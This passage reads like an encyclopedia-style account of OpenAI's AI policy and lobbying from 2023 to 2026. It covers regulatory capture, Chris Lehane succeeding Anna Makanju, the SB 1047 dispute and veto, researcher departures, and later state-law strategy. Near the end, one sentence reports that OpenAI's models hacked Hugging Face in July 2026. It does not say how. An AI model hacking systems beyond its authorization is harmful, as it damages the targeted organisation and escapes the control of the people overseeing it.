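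Leufer told TIME that OpenAI boasted about its safety practices but refused to let lawmakers make them a legal minimum. This is slightly unfair, because OpenAI offered to write misuse assessments and safeguards into the Act. But it wanted an exemption from stricter duties in exchange, and its wording did not provide for outside checks.

OpenAI was more inconsistent about what it wanted governments to regulate. It told the EU that a model's use should determine whether strict duties applied, which was close to the position IBM defended at the Senate hearing. But Altman told the senators to license models according to their capabilities. These positions are compatible if governments regulate current models through their uses and future ones directly, and OpenAI may well have believed in that combination. It was also convenient for the company to support strict rules for models it had not yet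 built while resisting them for products it was already selling.

### Regulatory capture

Some critics worried more about the rules OpenAI wanted than about those it opposed. They feared regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. "He's not only an expert, he's a stakeholder," Marietje Schaake, a Stanford fellow and former member of the European Parliament, said of Altman. She told The New York Times that his proposals on licensing and testing could favor established AI companies like his.

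A company that wants to capture regulation needs rules to exist and benefits from helping to write them, so Makanju's statement that OpenAI was not trying to "quash regulations" does not answer the concern about regulatory capture. At the Senate hearing, Kennedy asked whether there were people qualified to run the new agency, and Altman offered to send recommendations. He probably meant to be helpful, and few people outside the industry had the expertise. But critics of capture fear a regulator staffed on the advice of a company it licenses.

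The lighter rules Altman proposed for small developers partly answer Schaake. They would have protected a start-up until its models became good enough to compete with OpenAI's. The start-up would then have needed a license, which OpenAI could get more easily because it had more money and a larger policy staff. The seriousness of that barrier would have depended on the cost of the license and the independence of the agency, and Altman specified neither.

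Congress never created the licensing regime, so the fear of regulatory capture remains untested in the United States. The EU did pass a law, and it doesn't look much like capture. OpenAI avoided the high-risk label, but the law places the heaviest duties for model developers on the few companies with the most powerful models, including OpenAI.

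## The change of leadership in 2024 and the dispute over SB 1047

Chris Lehane replaced Makanju as OpenAI's head of policy in August 2024. The company was then fighting SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models that some OpenAI employees supported. OpenAI had publicly opposed the bill before Lehane's promotion, and some of its arguments dated back to 2023, but Lapowsky's profile of Lehane treats the dispute as the first big fight of a more aggressive OpenAI.

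Lehane's background was in combative politics. In the Clinton White House he worked to discredit the president's investigators during the Monica Lewinsky scandal. A book on damage control that he co-wrote in 2012 includes the commandment "Respond with Overwhelming Force." He later helped Airbnb resist local housing rules and set up Fairshake, a super PAC (a fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that campaigned against candidates critical of cryptocurrency.

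### From Makanju to Lehane

Lehane first helped Altman as a consultant in November 2023, when Altman was briefly removed as chief executive. According to Lapowsky, he joined OpenAI in early 2024 as vice president of public works. Makanju still ran Global Affairs, and on May 29 she signed a letter as its vice president answering Senator Mark Warner's questions about an industry accord on deceptive AI in elections (Makanju 2024). The two therefore overlapped for several months, but no public source explains how they divided the work.

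The New York Times reported on August 30 that Lehane had become vice president of global policy. He was already on OpenAI's executive team, according to *OpenAI Names Political Veteran Chris Lehane As Head Of Global Policy* (2024), a Reuters story carried by NDTV. Makanju became vice president of global impact.

OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois presented this as a reorganization for growth, according to Agarwal (2024) in *OpenAI Appoints Political Veteran Chris Lehane as Head of Global Policy*. Makanju would lead efforts to make OpenAI's technology accessible around the world, work closely with Lehane on policy, and remain a key liaison to governments.

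A former employee told Lapowsky that OpenAI had moved Makanju involuntarily, to a less prominent role. OpenAI declined to comment on personnel.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem, because OpenAI did not say in its description whether Makanju wanted to move. The claim about prominence is easy to believe. She gave up a department of about 35 people, and by March 2025 Lehane was chief global affairs officer, a more senior version of her old title. The claim that she moved against her will comes only from one anonymous person who was unhappy with the direction of the policy team. That person may well be right, but nobody has confirmed the claim on the record.

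### What SB 1047 required

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047 to prevent severe harms from the most powerful AI models, such as attacks on critical infrastructure or help with making biological weapons. NDTV and a letter from two former OpenAI employees describe its main requirements. Developers would have to:

- take "reasonable care" that their models did not cause a catastrophe, and be able to shut them down;
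- publish a safety and security protocol, with sensitive details removed;
- send the state's attorney general a statement that they were complying.

Developers that broke these rules would have risked lawsuits and civil penalties. The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers to the attorney general. It would have set up CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, according to *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a press release from Wiener's office.

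The bill did not require a government permit. In that respect it was weaker than the licensing regime Altman had proposed to the Senate in May 2023.

### OpenAI's objections

OpenAI (2024) set out its opposition in a letter to Wiener signed by Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and dated August 21, nine days before the news of Lehane's promotion. Kwon mainly argued that the federal government should regulate the most powerful models. He wrote that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security and that federal agencies had the expertise to deal with them. The bill gave enforcement to California's attorney general and a new state board, which would compete with the federal government for the few people qualified to do the work.

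Kwon also warned that the bill would "slow the pace of innovation" and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He accepted that states could write narrower rules, for example on deepfakes or bias in hiring.

Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was nearly true, since Kwon objected to who would enforce the bill but did not identify any duty that OpenAI would be unable to meet. Wiener also called the warning about companies leaving a "tired argument," because the bill covered any company serving Californians, wherever it had its headquarters, as Fortune (2024) reported. That did not answer another warning in Kwon's letter, taken from Representative Zoe Lofgren, that companies might not release models in California at all, though few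 companies would willingly give up so large a market.

The most detailed criticism came from William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI because they no longer trusted it to develop AI safely. Kokotajlo had worked on its policy staff. In their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), sent to California's leaders the day after Kwon's, they wrote that OpenAI had already agreed to most of the bill's requirements in voluntary commitments made to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. The bill would let the public check whether companies kept those promises and would impose consequences if they did not.

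Saunders and Kokotajlo also answered the argument for federal rules. They wrote that Congress had shown no willingness to pass meaningful ones, and that if it ever did, it could override California's law. This was the strongest point against Kwon's position, because it meant California could act and still leave room for Congress. The federal bills that Kwon's letter endorsed would have supported the government's AI Safety Institute, researchers' access to computing, and AI education. As Kwon described them, none would have placed a binding safety duty on OpenAI.

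OpenAI's rival Anthropic instead raised specific concerns, asked for changes and then concluded that the bill was probably beneficial on balance. Saunders and Kokotajlo disliked some of those changes but thought companies should negotiate this way. Kwon thanked Wiener's staff for several months of discussions, so OpenAI may have asked for changes too, but his letter does not mention any.

### How much Lehane's promotion explains

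OpenAI told Lapowsky that it had opposed SB 1047 before Lehane officially took over policy. The date of the letter supports this, and the months of discussions with Wiener's office took place while Makanju was still in charge. But Lehane was already a vice president and could have influenced the decision without running the policy team. No public evidence shows that he did, or what Makanju thought of the bill.

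OpenAI had also made similar arguments before. Altman had asked Congress for a federal regulator in 2023, and a preference for federal rules followed from that request. Kwon's warning about an exodus resembled Altman's 2023 suggestion that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe. In Brussels, OpenAI had already lobbied against strict duties while supporting the general aim of regulation.

Kwon's letter, written when a legislature was about to vote on binding rules, did not mention licensing, which OpenAI had called for at the Senate hearing. The omission shows that OpenAI had retreated from its best-known request before Lehane took the job.

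Lehane may have had more effect on how hard OpenAI fought. The company reportedly paused plans to expand its San Francisco offices while it pressed Governor Gavin Newsom for a veto. OpenAI declined to discuss those plans with Lapowsky. If the report is accurate, this was a harsher tactic than any known from Makanju's dealings with Washington. But Kwon and Altman were senior enough to have ordered the pause themselves.

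### The employees' letter and the veto

The legislature passed the bill at the end of August. On September 9, about 120 current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, released a statement asking for it to become law. They wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). The signers included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling AI smarter than people.

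Kwon sent a note to OpenAI's staff encouraging them to sign if they wanted to. This suggests that the company did not suppress all dissent, though only Lapowsky's article reports the note. Letting employees disagree in public also did OpenAI little harm, since the company had already told Newsom its position.

Some longtime employees were surprised that OpenAI opposed a bill they considered fairly light. The former employee told Lapowsky that the policy team "had gone too far off leash" and was attacking bills that people at the company supported. It is unclear how many employees agreed, because Axios did not report how many of the 120 worked at OpenAI, and at least one of them, Leike, had left.

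Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, the result OpenAI wanted. Representative Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco's mayor and the US Chamber of Commerce also opposed the bill, and eight members of Congress had urged a veto in August. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's letter or its reported pressure over the offices was decisive in the veto.

### Researchers and the policy team

Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, after studying AI policy there for more than six years. He was by then its senior adviser on AGI readiness, meaning how well prepared the company and the world were for much more capable AI. In a post explaining his departure, he said he lacked time for research he considered important. He also found it hard to write about everything he wanted to, because OpenAI was so prominent and so many people reviewed what it published. He wanted to be less biased and to be seen as less biased, and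 he said he had already told executives and the board much of what he thought they needed to do.

Lapowsky quoted Brundage's complaint that the publishing constraints "have become too much." Brundage's full post is milder. He thought some constraints were reasonable and had helped write several versions of them. He could not say which of his reasons for leaving mattered most, and he did not mention Lehane or SB 1047 among them. He still recommended OpenAI as an employer to most people.

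His wish for independence is relevant to the policy team, however. He wrote that people were "right to question policy ideas coming from industry" because of companies' financial interests. That problem existed under Makanju too, but it grew as OpenAI had more business to protect and more laws to oppose.

OpenAI broke up Brundage's AGI Readiness team after he left. Its economic researchers moved under Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist and a former Biden administration official. Bourgeois credited Lehane with pushing to hire him. In December 2025, WIRED reported that the economic researcher Tom Cunningham had also left, worried that the team was becoming an advocacy arm for the company. Cunningham's departure is better evidence of Lehane's effect on research than Brundage's, although Bourgeois defended the team's analysis as rigorous. The former employee also told Lapowsky, without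 giving names, that Lehane's growing influence had contributed to some safety-focused colleagues' decisions to leave.

### Comparisons of the two leaders

A former Biden administration official told Lapowsky that Makanju was "a straight shooter" who "genuinely cared about AI safety." The official had never worked directly with Lehane, so his praise is weak evidence of how the two differed.

Lehane's admirers and critics agree that he fights hard. A friend and former colleague said he would never simply tell people what they wanted to hear. In a talk at Amherst College, Lehane said that people who attack you should pay "some type of price," at least by having their motives exposed. OpenAI's approach to senators in 2023 had been much gentler.

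OpenAI's later conduct sometimes fits that advice. During a lawsuit over its plan to restructure as a for-profit company, it subpoenaed nonprofits that had criticized the plan. One was Encode, a small group that also supported SB 53, a newer California AI safety bill. Encode's general counsel accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate the bill's supporters. OpenAI replied that its lawyers, not Lehane, handled such requests, and Kwon called them routine. Lehane's reputation makes it easy to attribute every aggressive act by the company to him, but often there is no evidence that he was involved.

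### Policy work after August 2024

OpenAI's Washington team grew after the November election, and its message changed. Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) reports that by March 2025, leading AI companies had moved from "begging for regulation" to promoting policies for growth and for beating China. Because other leading AI companies made the same shift, the new administration probably explains more of it than Lehane does.

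OpenAI's retreat from licensing was complete by June 2026. Altman wanted Congress to fund testing by the Commerce Department instead of requiring approvals before release, according to *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026). But in September OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules, including independent assessments and "pre-deployment evaluation gates," according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). An evaluation gate need not be a government permit, but it is much closer to Altman's 2023 proposal than his position in June was. Lehane ran policy throughout, so a change of leader cannot explain the reversal.

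Lehane also adopted a strategy that was hard to reconcile with Kwon's 2024 letter. Under what he calls "reverse federalism", large states pass similar laws, which together become a national standard while Congress does nothing. New York, for instance, rewrote its AI safety bill to resemble SB 53, which California had already enacted, and Lehane praised the result. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. A month earlier, its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

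OpenAI hired three people for this state work, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*. They included Jessica Schumer, a former Obama administration official and the daughter of Senator Chuck Schumer, and Caulder Harvill-Childs, a Republican who had worked for the speaker of Georgia's House.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants federal law to override state AI rules. Stan (2026) argued in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that OpenAI's interest in "who holds the pen" stayed constant. Lapowsky reported that Lehane had input into the super PAC's creation. OpenAI stated in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had given no money to super PACs, did not direct Leading the Future, and left employees free to donate or advise in a personal capacity. That separates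 the company legally from the super PAC, but it may do little to reassure a lawmaker facing the super PAC's advertisements.

Makanju stayed at OpenAI as vice president of global impact until 2026. In mid-April of that year she was due to join the OpenAI Foundation, the company's affiliated nonprofit, as head of AI for civil society and philanthropy. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor described her task as helping nonprofits and philanthropic institutions use AI to expand their work. His announcement did not mention a role with governments.
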